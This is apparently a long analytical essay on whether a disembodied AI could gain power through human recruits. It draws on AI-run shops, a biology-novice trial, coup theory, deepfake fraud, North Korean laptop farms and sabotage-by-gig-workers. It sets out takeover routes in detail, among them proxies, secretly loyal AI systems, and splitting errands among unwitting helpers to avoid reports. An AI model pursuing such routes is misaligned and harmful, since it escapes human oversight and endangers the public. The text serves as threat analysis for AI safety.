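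Both systems did much better at buying services from established companies. Mona set up the electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Luna, as News Anyway reports, arranged rubbish collection and the installation of a security system. Neither needed to know about power grids or alarms, because the companies supplied that expertise. This is the best evidence for the recruitment objection in the two experiments. Much of modern logistics, including freight, storage and computing, can be bought and used without understanding it. The customer must be able to sign a contract, though, and Andon Labs did that part. Choosing a supplier also takes some competence. Luna picked a shopfront painter based in Afghanistan, apparently because it got stuck near the top of an alphabetical list of locations.

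The two businesses also lose money, but this is weaker evidence of bad management than the lost rota and the missing bread, which a difficult location can't explain. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts the shop's revenue at about $20,000 over its first five months, or $4,000 a month. Andon Labs signed a lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), so an experienced shopkeeper might well have lost money there too. Using the AI model cost roughly another $20,000. In Stockholm, the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days in November, and on many days the AI cost as much as the café took in, as Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. Neither experiment had a human manager running a similar business for comparison.

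Some of these weaknesses look easy to fix. In Project Vend, an earlier collaboration between Andon Labs and Anthropic, an AI ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, lost money and let staff talk it into selling metal cubes at a loss. In a second phase, the companies gave it a newer model, a customer database and tools for tracking stock, and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared, though Anthropic still found it naive about contracts and impostors. So ordinary software can supply part of the missing competence. This weakens the timing argument because the AI would become competent itself sooner, which is a different reason from the one the recruitment objection gives.

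Leniency towards staff is another weakness that need not last. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, points to tests in which more ruthless models made more profit. Luna's patience with late employees may therefore reflect its training more than its abilities.

### Skill that is hard to write down

A good plan fails if nobody can carry out its steps. A novice can read in a recipe to knead dough until it feels elastic, but won't know when to stop without having felt elastic dough before. This tacit knowledge is an obstacle for an AI that tries to turn low-paid, unskilled recruits into skilled ones by sending them instructions. Workplaces also rely on tacit knowledge, such as which suppliers will help when a delivery is late.

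*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether AI can transfer practical skill. The study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on a series of practical tasks in a biology laboratory, for up to 39 sessions of four hours, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone, including videos and forums, or the internet and the leading language models of the time.

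The trial's main measure was how many people finished the core series of tasks. Four of 77 people (5.2 percent) did so with the models, and five of 76 (6.6 percent) did so without them. The difference is well within chance, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A later, unplanned analysis pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

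Participants with the models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish. This fits the idea that written guidance helps people start and find the next step more than it helps them do each step properly. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, above any single AI model, probably because a video shows how a movement looks. Over the eight weeks, participants with the models came to think less of the models' help, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

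The trial is a fairly good test of the claim that instructions can replace skill, and its results weigh against that claim. But recruitment by an AI would differ from the trial in several ways. Models have improved since 2025. Participants had to work out what to ask and often struggled to get accurate answers, whereas a capable AI manager would decide what to tell its recruits. An AI with many recruits could also keep the few who turn out to be good at the work, but it would have to identify them. In the trial, blinded independent assessors judged who had succeeded.

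The easiest way to make up for missing tacit knowledge is to hire someone who has it. The owner of a building firm does not need to know how to weld, because they can hire a welder and judge the welder by certificates, references and customer reviews. An AI can likewise use its influence to acquire competence, and for recognised trades this should work about as well as it does for any other employer with money. It works less well for unusual projects, for which there is no certificate, and for managing a project as a whole. An AI that hires a manager has to judge whether the manager is any good, with nobody above the manager to ask. It also has to tell the manager what the project is for, or accept a manager who does not know what to aim at.

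### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo had most of the resources that an AI with great influence over people could hope to gain. It was very rich, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, had thousands of devoted followers in Japan and more in Russia. The group sought out educated, well-off young adults, so its recruits brought scientific training as well as labor. Many had given up their jobs and families, and they obeyed Asahara more than any employer could expect.

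Asahara predicted an apocalyptic war and wanted Aum to rule afterwards. On 20 March 1995, members released poison gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. It was one of the worst attacks in Japan since the Second World War, but it did not bring Aum closer to power. The group had spent years trying to acquire more destructive weapons. One senior member made eight trips to Russia, where Aum had followers and contacts in the security forces, but the group never got the nuclear material it wanted.

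Studies of Aum give several explanations for this gap between resources and results, and most of them concern the leadership. In a group built around one man, his beliefs and wishes shape what everyone else works on. Aum's leaders kept investing in the same kind of weapon through repeated failures, perhaps partly to justify what they had already spent. Al Qaeda also had plenty of committed people and an interest in such weapons, but it gave up on them after its own failures and adapted methods it already knew.

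Controlling the recruits also went badly. Eate (2008) compares Aum with the left-wing extremist group Sekigun (Red Army) and asks why both groups, in pursuit of an ideal society, ended up torturing their own members. He attributes this to hierarchy and discipline, and to both groups' failure to offer a better alternative to the state they opposed. Such violence must also make it harder for members to tell their leaders that something is not working.

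The baristas who warned Mona about the eggs had no special respect for it and did not want to clean up. People who believe a chatbot is a sentient being with a mission might be much slower to point out its mistakes. So the loyal, unpaid helpers who would hold a lease for years may be worse at catching them than bored employees, and an AI that planned poorly would need the employees more.

Aum is only one case, and its weak point was its human leadership. An AI would not necessarily cling to a failing plan out of pride, and it might listen to its scientists. Aum also killed people despite falling far short of its aims. Its record does not support the idea that many capable, devoted recruits can make up for bad direction.

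### Workers coached by an AI

The strongest argument on the other side assumes that the AI directs people extremely well. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI before founding the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made it in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. He expects superintelligent AI systems to build a robot economy eventually but to begin with millions of human workers in factories and special economic zones. He said each worker would be "kind of like a 'moist robot'" and would not need to know anything about construction. An AI would watch through the worker's phone, explain where every part goes and correct mistakes as they happened.

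Coaching of this kind could partly solve the problem of tacit knowledge. Participants in the laboratory trial had to notice that something had gone wrong and then describe it, though many also uploaded pictures. A coach who watches all the time can notice mistakes for them. Coaching would work best for jobs whose mistakes are visible, such as fitting a panel the wrong way round, and worst for jobs that depend on touch, such as tightening a bolt, because a phone camera does not show how tight it is.

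Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the institute Forethought, try to estimate how much physical production could grow if AI directed human labour. They multiply three factors:

| Source of the gain | Estimated increase in output | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
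| Better-run organizations | 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | Office workers move to physical work once AI does their jobs |

The product is 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds to about 10. The forum version suggests that this could happen within a few years. In the paper's account, AI-directed labour comes before fully automated factories because it requires better thinking but not better robots. The paper also predicts that AI will master physical tasks later than cognitive ones, since data on physical work is expensive to collect. It therefore agrees with the timing argument about the order in which abilities arrive, but denies that the delay would protect anyone for long.

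Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and there are reasons to think the estimate is high. Better managers explain only part of why top firms are three times as productive. These firms may also have newer machines, better locations and more experienced staff. Davidson and Hadshar allow for part of this by using a more cautious comparison for firms than for workers. The best workers owe some of their lead to strength and years of practice, which an AI cannot pass on through a week of phone instructions.

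Additional workers account for a factor of 2 in the total. The other two factors, which multiply to 6, come from directing people better than their present bosses do. An AI that can recruit but cannot manage would get at most the factor of 2, and could end up worse off, since people who follow bad instructions waste materials as well as time. Kokotajlo's coach likewise has to know where every part goes before it can tell anyone.

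Both scenarios also describe legal work for employers that operate openly. Kokotajlo imagines a very rich company that buys car factories, and the office workers in the Forethought estimate change jobs because their old ones have disappeared. A hidden AI would have to do the same work with fewer people and worse suppliers, and it could not advertise what it was building.

Given these scenarios, the recruitment objection is a good answer to the claim that an AI without a body is harmless. If an AI can already plan a factory, inspect the work and change the plan when something breaks, people are an excellent substitute for robots, and the AI could act in the physical world long before robots are good enough. The weak deceiver in the timing argument lacks those abilities as well as a body, and hiring people does not supply them. So $t_R$ depends mainly on when AI systems learn to manage, which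 could be years before they have capable robots but is still some time after they first lie convincingly.

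## Control of institutions through the people inside them

An AI that manages people badly could try to gain control of an organization that already runs well. Armies, banks and ministries have their own planners, inspectors and chains of command, and whoever controls one can use its staff's skills without having them. So an AI without organizational competence might be able to turn people's work into power through an institution, even if it couldn't do so with strangers fitting out a warehouse.

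In well-documented cases, outsiders have obtained a single decision from an organization, held a post in it, or commanded it. These degrees of control required very different things of the people who achieved them.

### One decision

Early in 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm with more than 18,000 staff, joined a video call with what seemed to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The people he saw were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people's faces and voices. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee put aside his initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers. He realised it was a fraud when he checked with the company. By the time the police heard about it on 29 January, all the money had gone, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

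The fraudsters used the authority Arup had given one employee, but never controlled any part of the firm. They were therefore limited to what he could do, and they lost their influence over him as soon as he made an enquiry. Arup told reporters that its operations had continued as normal and that the attack had not compromised its internal systems, according to Tech Monitor.

The disguise was easy to make. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, told the World Economic Forum (2025) that the means of copying a voice or face are "freely available to someone with very little technical skill". The fraudsters also had to know which employee could make large payments and whose request he would find hard to refuse. That takes some knowledge of how companies work, but far less than running a company does.

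The case is good evidence that influence alone can get a large organization to make a valuable decision. At the median pay on RentAHuman, the money would have paid for about a million errands, but an AI that stole it would still have to plan and check those errands, with the same difficulties as before. A single decision would matter more to a takeover if it were irreversible, but organizations usually require several people to approve irreversible decisions.

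### A post on the payroll

For years, North Korean programmers have worked remotely for American companies that believed they were hiring Americans. They apply under stolen identities, and paid helpers in the United States make it look as if they live there. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) describes one such operation, which ran from about 2021 to October 2024. Its members used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, earning the North Korean government more than $5 million.

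The American side consisted of only six people. Kejia Wang supervised at least five others, who kept hundreds of company computers in their homes for the workers to use from abroad. They also set up shell companies to receive the wages. The six earned nearly $700,000 in total. In a separate case, Christina Chapman charged the North Koreans $176,850 for similar help, according to Fortune (2025). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income* describes a man in Kyiv who supplied stolen identities that got workers into 40 companies.

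These schemes are the closest real match to what the recruitment objection describes. The programmers had no address, legal identity or bank account in the United States, and an AI has none of these anywhere. Hired locals supplied all three, and six of them were enough for the programmers to work for more than 100 employers.

The schemes also show that an employer who cannot sue can sometimes trust hired helpers with far more than the $60 the earlier calculation suggested. Millions of dollars passed through accounts that Wang and his partner controlled, and they sent much of it on. The simplest explanation is that stealing one batch of wages would have cost them years of income from the scheme. An AI with steady earnings could give its helpers the same incentive.

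Personal ties may have helped too. Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme, one of whom was a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. Besides influencing their helpers, the North Koreans had to pass for competent programmers and do enough work to keep their jobs. The helpers gave them a presence in the country, but this would have been of little use to someone who couldn't write software. Today's AI systems can write software, so programming jobs are among the first posts they could hold in secret.

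A job gives the person in it access to a company's data, but little authority over people. Some of the workers reached source code and other sensitive data. Over about ten weeks in 2024, one of them got into the files of a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and stole technical data covered by arms-export rules. That is serious espionage, but the Justice Department does not describe anyone gaining control of a company. Junior programmers cannot give orders at their firms, even if there are a hundred of them at a hundred different firms. Several jobs at the same firm would be more useful, since the people in them could approve each other's work.

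### Command, and what officers expect

Someone who commands an organization can expect its members to carry out orders as a matter of course. Military coups are the best-studied way of gaining such command suddenly and illegally. The political scientist Naunihal Singh examined coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 for his book *Seizing Power* (2014), and interviewed officers who had been on either side of coups in Ghana. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in a review in Good Authority). He rejects both the view that a coup is a battle, won by the stronger side, and the view that it is a kind of election, won by the more popular side.

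In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says that officers who must choose a side in a coup want above all to avoid a civil war. The safest way to do that is to join whichever side everyone else is joining. According to a review by the historian Danny Orbach, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice.

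A small calculation shows how this allows an unpopular coup to succeed. Let $p$ be an officer's estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds, $L$ the cost to him of ending up on the losing side, and $g$ the cost to his conscience of joining plotters he disapproves of. Joining them costs him $(1-p)L + g$ on average, and staying loyal costs him $pL$. He joins if

$$p > \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{g}{L}\right).$$

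An officer who doesn't care who governs joins a coup once he thinks it is more likely to succeed than fail. If another officer disapproves of the coup, and his disapproval weighs 40 percent as much as the punishment for being on the losing side, he joins once he puts its chance of success above 70 percent. The plotters can therefore win him over by raising his estimate of that chance, even if he still disapproves of them. The chance depends on what the other officers do, so a convincing claim that the coup has already won can cause it to succeed.

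Much of what coup plotters do fits this account. They seize the radio station and announce that the army is behind them. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, describes another of Singh's examples in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025). The plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence as agreement. Davidson explains that, by the same logic, a tenth of the army can beat the rest if most of the rest oppose the coup but don't know that their colleagues do too.

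In the Soviet coup attempt of 1991, the plotters had the support of the top commanders and far more force than the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin. According to Singh's explanation, as summarized by Orbach, they lost because Yeltsin's side spread the story that they were feeble old generals whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey, and called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment. This is one of the strongest cases of influence defeating superior force.

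Critics think Singh takes the argument too far. Orbach points out that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana and that starting in 1950 leaves out important earlier coups. German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 assured their colleagues that the whole army was with them, but both sides believed that soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he was alive. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers were beginning to lean towards the rebels until the emperor, whom even the rebels considered divine, ordered the army to put them down. In the formula, $g$ is larger than $L$ for many people in these cases, so no estimate of success is high enough to move them.

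In *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, her review of the book for The Strategy Bridge, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz adds a case from Singh's research. The plotters in Ghana in 1967 controlled the messages that officers received, but middle-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested them.

### What rank is worth

Singh found that coups are more likely to succeed when their leaders hold higher rank. He attributes this to senior generals' connections and influence, which help them control information and make the outcome look settled. If a junior officer announces that the army has changed sides, people may doubt that he is in a position to know.

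Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, used newer data to compare coup attempts by elite officers with those by all other officers, whom they call combat officers. Elite officers, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta, succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts, and combat officers in 29 percent. The data cover 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 succeeded. Singh's list also has a success rate of about half, with 238 successes in 471 attempts.

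The division between coups by combat officers and elite coups depends on the plotters' political position, which rank indicates only roughly. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both in 1952, when he led the coup that brought the army to power in Egypt, and in 1954, when he pushed aside General Naguib. Albrecht and colleagues class the first as a coup by combat officers and the second as an elite coup, because by 1954 Nasser belonged to the junta.

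Plotters choose when to act, as Capozza points out in *When Coups Win*, so the success rates partly measure how much risk they are willing to take. Senior officers may do better because they have more to lose and wait for a better moment, so someone simply made a general would not necessarily succeed three times out of four. In Capozza's theoretical model, the outcome of a coup depends on arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and adding more people contributes nothing. On that model, the 12,000 helpers imagined earlier for a very popular chatbot would have no effect on a coup.

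Albrecht and colleagues left out attempts led by people from outside the armed forces, so their figures don't cover them. But the pattern is discouraging for an outsider, because a stranger on the internet who claimed the army had changed sides would be even harder to believe than a major who did.

An AI could try to get around this by impersonating a general, much as the Arup fraudsters impersonated a finance chief. Singh's account makes this more worrying than ordinary fraud, because a false announcement can become true if enough officers act on it. But the real general can deny it, and during a coup everyone is trying to find out what the others are doing. Defenders can shape expectations too, and they have the advantage of a voice that people already recognise. In Turkey in 2016, rebels occupied a major television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Erdogan reached the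 public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Singh recalled in an interview with WNYC Studios that King Juan Carlos defeated a coup in Spain in 1981 by speaking against it on television in his military uniform.

Faked messages would be most useful in a coup that somebody else had started, because they could make the weaker side look like the winner for a few hours. If there were no troops in the streets, officers could find out by telephone that no coup was under way.

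Private persuasion, which AI systems are good at, is poorly suited to coordinating a coup. An officer who hears from a chatbot that his colleagues support the coup learns nothing about what they have heard or believe. A broadcast or a meeting works because everyone knows that the others are listening too. An AI would need to arrange something equally public, which would probably require help from people with rank.

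### Ambitious people as proxies

An AI without rank could instead support someone who has it or wants it. A proxy is a person in power who acts on an AI's behalf or follows its advice, and some writers on AI safety think proxies would be enough for a takeover. Lenin and Hitler began with little power but became dictators who could order whole countries to build whatever they wanted. An AI could find people with similar ambitions and help them with strategy, speeches and money. It could support many at once, then concentrate on those who made progress.

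Critics usually object that such men were lucky, because wars and economic collapse created opportunities nobody could have planned. Defenders of the proxy argument reply that Lenin failed for years before the war created his opportunity, and that an AI could wait as well. They also point out that both Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, which suggests that ambition and skill contributed a lot to the outcome.

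Supporting many people helps less than it seems if they all need the same opportunity. Suppose each of 100 proxies has a 1 percent chance of taking over a country. If their chances are independent, at least one succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

Now suppose that no proxy can succeed without a national crisis, that a crisis has a 10 percent chance of happening, and that each proxy has a 10 percent chance of success if one does. Each proxy still has a 1 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now only about 10 percent, because they all fail if there is no crisis. An AI could spread its proxies over many countries, whose crises would be less closely linked. But controlling one of those countries would usually be of little help in controlling the rest.

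In a second version of the argument, the AI needs only one proxy, the head of a leading AI company. Such people already tend to expect good things from AI and to think well of what they have built, so an AI would be reinforcing views they already hold. The company's models write software for customers everywhere and talk to hundreds of millions of people. An AI that could direct those models through the company's head might have them hide spyware in the software or look for more helpers among the users.

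The head of a company still has to give orders to its staff, who would refuse some of them, as the commenter in the 2014 thread pointed out. Engineers would have to build the spyware or fail to notice it. The AI could more easily persuade a chief executive to make lawful decisions that happen to suit it, such as giving it more computing power or fewer checks. It would argue that it was safe, but a system that really was safe would make much the same argument. The chief executive would need evidence from a source other than the AI to tell the two apart.

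A more general reply to both versions is that power resembles an efficient market, where easy profits are rare because investors quickly buy anything underpriced. Ambitious people have likewise been looking for easy routes to power for thousands of years, and their rivals have learned to block the ones they found. Unlike software, which stays vulnerable until somebody repairs it, people notice that something strange is going on and resist. And if AI makes persuasion easy, rivals can use it as well.

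The reply is right about the long run, but the market adjusts slowly. The US government publicly warned about North Korean remote workers in May 2022. The scheme Wang managed continued for more than two years after that, at large companies with good reason to be careful. An AI that acted quickly could gain a lot during such a delay. How much it gained would depend on whether each success led to another before anyone responded, and neither the Arup fraud nor the payroll schemes led to anything close to command of the companies involved.

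The reply also depends on rivals remaining strong enough to resist, and a proxy who already governs can weaken them. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on his own power one at a time, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson's example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that observers widely considered authoritarian by 2020. A leader already trying to do this would welcome a clever adviser, so an AI would not have to manipulate him. But he would be pursuing his own ends and could ignore the adviser whenever they disagreed. Whether governing through such a person would count as an AI takeover is a separate question.

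### Replacing people instead of persuading them

The dictators in the proxy argument still needed soldiers, officials and workers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this need has protected societies from seizures of power throughout history, because people can refuse orders they consider wrong. Advanced AI could remove this need. The paper is about a single person or small group using AI to take over a state, including an established democracy.

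They describe three ways AI makes this easier. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him alone. The head of an AI project could secretly build such loyalty into systems that other institutions use, and have each generation of AI pass it on to the next. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

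In Singh's account, plotters have to convince the undecided majority of the army that the coup has already succeeded. If much of the army consisted of machines, their designers would have decided in advance how they would behave in a crisis. Davidson told Filan that it might be enough for 10 percent of the systems to be secretly loyal to the plotters, if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A few human battalions have succeeded when the rest of the army stayed out of the way, but in this scenario nobody would have to persuade the rest to do so.

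An AI that manipulates soldiers needs skill in influencing people, and would lose the soldiers' cooperation if they found out. It wouldn't need their cooperation if it could replace them with machines that do a soldier's job, but Davidson and colleagues say this requires AI far beyond what existed when they wrote. They assume systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and robots that can fully replace human soldiers and manual workers. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production, but admit that robots still need significant technical progress.

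The weak deceiver in the timing argument could not carry out such a coup. In the earlier notation, replacing people moves a society towards $t_C$, the date when AI no longer needs recruits, but does little to bring $t_R$ forward.

The two routes could still be combined. As machines take over more of the work, an AI needs to influence fewer people, and eventually perhaps only the leader who decides to deploy the machines. Davidson and colleagues mention a case in which a coup leader uses AI systems that only pretend to share his aims. His coup might succeed for a while, until the systems he had unwittingly helped took power for themselves and needed no more human helpers.

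### Authority that organizations give away

An AI may also gain authority without influencing anyone. Davidson and colleagues expect competition to push AI companies and armies towards automation. Governments may automate to provide better services, save money or strengthen their leaders. In one of their scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers refuse because the limits would slow the work. In another, an army under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first if the two conflict.

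In these scenarios, people hand authority to an AI for ordinary reasons, such as cost, speed or fear of a competitor, not because it tricked them. The same was true on a small scale when Andon Labs gave Luna a shop, a credit card and the power to hire.

An AI that gains authority in this way avoids many of the difficulties an outsider faces. It does not need a false identity, and staff follow its instructions because their employer told them to. It also has the legal standing that a hidden employer lacks.

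But the owner sets limits on that authority. Andon Labs' staff had the final say on Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee, and they could have closed the shop at any time. An army that had already discharged the soldiers its robots replaced would find it much harder to take the authority back.

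## Refusal, exposure and the number of people involved

An AI acting with its owners' authority can recruit openly, but one acting against their wishes has to find helpers secretly, and each person it approaches may refuse and tell someone. So the recruitment objection holds only if the AI can also gather enough help before anyone stops it.

### Each approach is a risk

Suppose an AI approaches $N$ people, and each of them reports it with probability $p$, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody reports it is

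$$(1-p)^N.$$

If one person in a hundred reports being approached by the AI, it has a 37 percent chance of approaching 100 people without being reported, but less than a 1 percent chance of approaching 500.

| Chance that one person reports | 10 people | 100 people | 500 people | 10,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20 | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | Almost 0 |
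| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 37% |

The risk of exposure depends on how many people the AI approaches, which may be far more than the number who help. If one in ten agrees, finding the fifty helpers for the warehouse takes 500 approaches. Demanding acts take many more approaches per helper. In the earlier estimate for such an act, a recruiter needed a million conversations to gain about 2,000 extra helpers. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-million chance of reporting the conversation, there would be just a 37 percent chance that nobody did.

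The formula treats each person's reaction as a separate event, but one request can look harmless to everybody or odd to everybody. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that nobody would report the AI's request and a 50 percent chance that 2 percent of people would. The average reporting rate is still 1 percent, but the chance that 500 people all keep quiet rises from under 1 percent to about 50 percent. An AI that finds a harmless-looking request could therefore get much further than expected from the average rate. Publicity works the other way, because people who had shrugged off a strange message may recognise it after one public warning and report it.

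### How long groups keep secrets

Helpers who stay on can also talk later. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how long a group can keep a secret, in order to test theories such as a faked moon landing. If $N$ people know the secret and each has a probability $p$ of giving it away in a year, the chance $L$ that it is out after $t$ years is

$$L = 1 - e^{-t\phi}, \qquad \phi = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

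The model assumes that members generally try to hide what they are doing, that a single leak from any of them ends the scheme, and that leaks happen independently. It leaves out the chance that outsiders discover the scheme on their own.

Grimes estimated $p$ from three secrets that came out, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least a half by then. Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme after about six years, and the agency had 30,000 staff. In the Tuskegee study, US health officials left African-American men's syphilis untreated for 25 years after a cure was available. Grimes put the size of the health service at 6,700 people. Both cases give a leak rate of about four in a million per person per year. The third case, unsound forensic work at the FBI, involved up to 500 people and lasted six years, which gives a rate 60 times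 higher.

Grimes used the lowest rate to calculate how many people can share a secret before the chance of exposure passes 5 percent. The last column shows the same calculation with the highest rate.

| Years of secrecy | People, at the lowest leak rate | People, at the highest leak rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | About 2,520 | 42 |
| 10 | About 1,260 | 21 |
| 20 | About 630 | 10 |
| 50 | About 250 | 4 |

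Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* agreed that more people and more time make exposure likelier, but argued that a basic mathematical error at the start spoiled the whole model. Grimes's *Correction* (March 2016) did fix a mistake. His original formula worked if the number of people stayed constant, but if members died off, it implied that the chance that the secret was already out could fall. He replaced it with a formula that adds up the risk over time. He maintained that his conclusions still stood, because they had assumed a constant number of people.

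The corrected formula still gives a secret at least a 37 percent chance of lasting a year, even if everybody on Earth knows it, because $\phi$ is a probability and can't exceed 1. This hardly matters for groups of a few hundred, but the formula overestimates the chance that very large groups will keep a secret.

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen raises more serious objections in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He points out that Grimes used only secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many never did, so the estimated leak rate could be too high. Grimes had admitted this possibility but thought his other choices more than made up for it. One was to count everyone at an institution, which lowers the estimated rate per person. Most of the National Security Agency's staff presumably knew little about PRISM, and if only 300 of them knew enough to expose it, the same calculation gives a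 leak rate 100 times higher.

Hagen also argues that one leak is not enough. Two NSA employees and an AT&T technician had revealed parts of the agency's surveillance before Snowden, with little effect, because only Snowden brought proof. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, and Peter Buxtun, a health service employee, repeatedly tried to stop the study, but it continued until the press reported on it in 1972. So a helper who reports an AI may achieve nothing, especially without a record of what the AI asked for.

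An AI would need to keep its plan secret only until people could no longer reverse what it had done, which might take weeks. Coup plotters reveal themselves on purpose, because undecided officers have to know about the coup before they can join the winning side.

Grimes's lowest rate is still a poor guide to recruits on the internet. It describes employees who had salaries, careers and colleagues to lose, and the intelligence staff among them also risked prison. A stranger who gets an odd offer from an unknown account loses nothing by showing it to a friend. For people who know what a scheme is for, even the higher rate in the table probably understates the risk of exposure.

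### Helpers who have nothing to tell

An AI can reduce the risk of exposure by not telling its helpers what they are helping with. Grimes notes that only people who know enough about a deception count towards $N$. The philosopher M R. X. Dentith, whom Hagen quotes, writes that you can be "involved in a conspiracy without realising you are conspiring".

Suppose a job takes five people who know its purpose, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them does is 77 percent. If the AI instead splits the job among 50 people who each see one dull errand, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of finding it odd enough to report, the chance of no report rises to 95 percent. Splitting the job makes a report less likely as long as the reporting rate falls by a larger factor than the number of people rises.

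Dividing the work among more people, so that each knows less, makes the plan longer. Like the warehouse project, a longer plan will probably fail if nobody checks the work. A skilled planner could check the steps, repair the failures and still keep each errand unremarkable. A weak deceiver would have to choose between a few people who know too much and many people whose work does not fit together.

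Some jobs don't suit unwitting helpers. No cover story makes breaking into a guarded building look innocent, and a general who helps to overthrow a government has to know that he is doing it. Helpers who don't know they are keeping a secret will tell the police, a landlord or a spouse whatever they are asked. They can't adapt the plan sensibly when something changes, because they don't know its aim, and they may stop as soon as they work it out. Unwitting help is therefore most useful early on, for buying, renting and carrying things, before the purpose becomes obvious near the end.

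### Saboteurs who found work online

The persuasion experiments could not show whether people would commit a serious crime for a stranger they had met online, but some people in Europe have done so. Western officials blame Russia for a wave of arson, vandalism and other sabotage since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Kremlin has denied such accusations.

*Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (Lanchès and Rekawek, 2026), a report for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and GLOBSEC, counts 151 cases up to February 2026, including 41 added since the previous report. Investigators have identified 172 perpetrators, according to Notes from Poland (2026), and Poland had 31 of the cases, more than any other country. About 95 percent of the perpetrators were "disposable agents" with no formal link to Russian intelligence, according to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, which cites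 ICCT's analysis. Some did not know they were working for Moscow, the Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The 145 agents in the Leiden University study *Russia's low-level agents* were mostly men, and their average age was in the mid-thirties. A report quoted by Fosse 107, a British radio station, describes a "gig-economy era" of sabotage, in which recruiters promise hundreds to thousands of euros for a job. That is far less than most people would want for risking prison, so the recruits must be unusually short of money, unusually reckless or mistaken about what they are doing.

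We can't estimate $p$ from these figures, because nobody has counted the people who ignored or refused an offer. ICCT also includes a case, whether planned or carried out, only if the evidence allows it to blame Moscow with confidence, so many cases enter the list late or never (The Moscow Times, 2026). German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, whereas ICCT attributes 15 cases in Germany to Russia over four years. Many of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, but the difference shows how hard it is to trace a damaged cable or a burnt van to whoever ordered it.

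The arrests also did not end the campaign. A state can lose a recruit, deny involvement and hire another. An AI on a company's servers is in a weaker position, because its owners could switch it off once they knew what it was doing. But they might not find out, since even the helper might not know that an AI was behind the errand. The formula therefore overstates the danger to an AI if $p$ includes reports that never lead back to it.

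Poland's internal security service says that Russia is moving from individual recruits to "professional" networks. The simplest explanation is that one-off recruits are cheap but limited, and larger operations need competent people who know each other. This would fit the evidence from the shop and the simulated projects that extra people are a poor substitute for organization. But a professional network is harder to keep ignorant, and each member who is caught can reveal more.

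### Two agents and two maintainers

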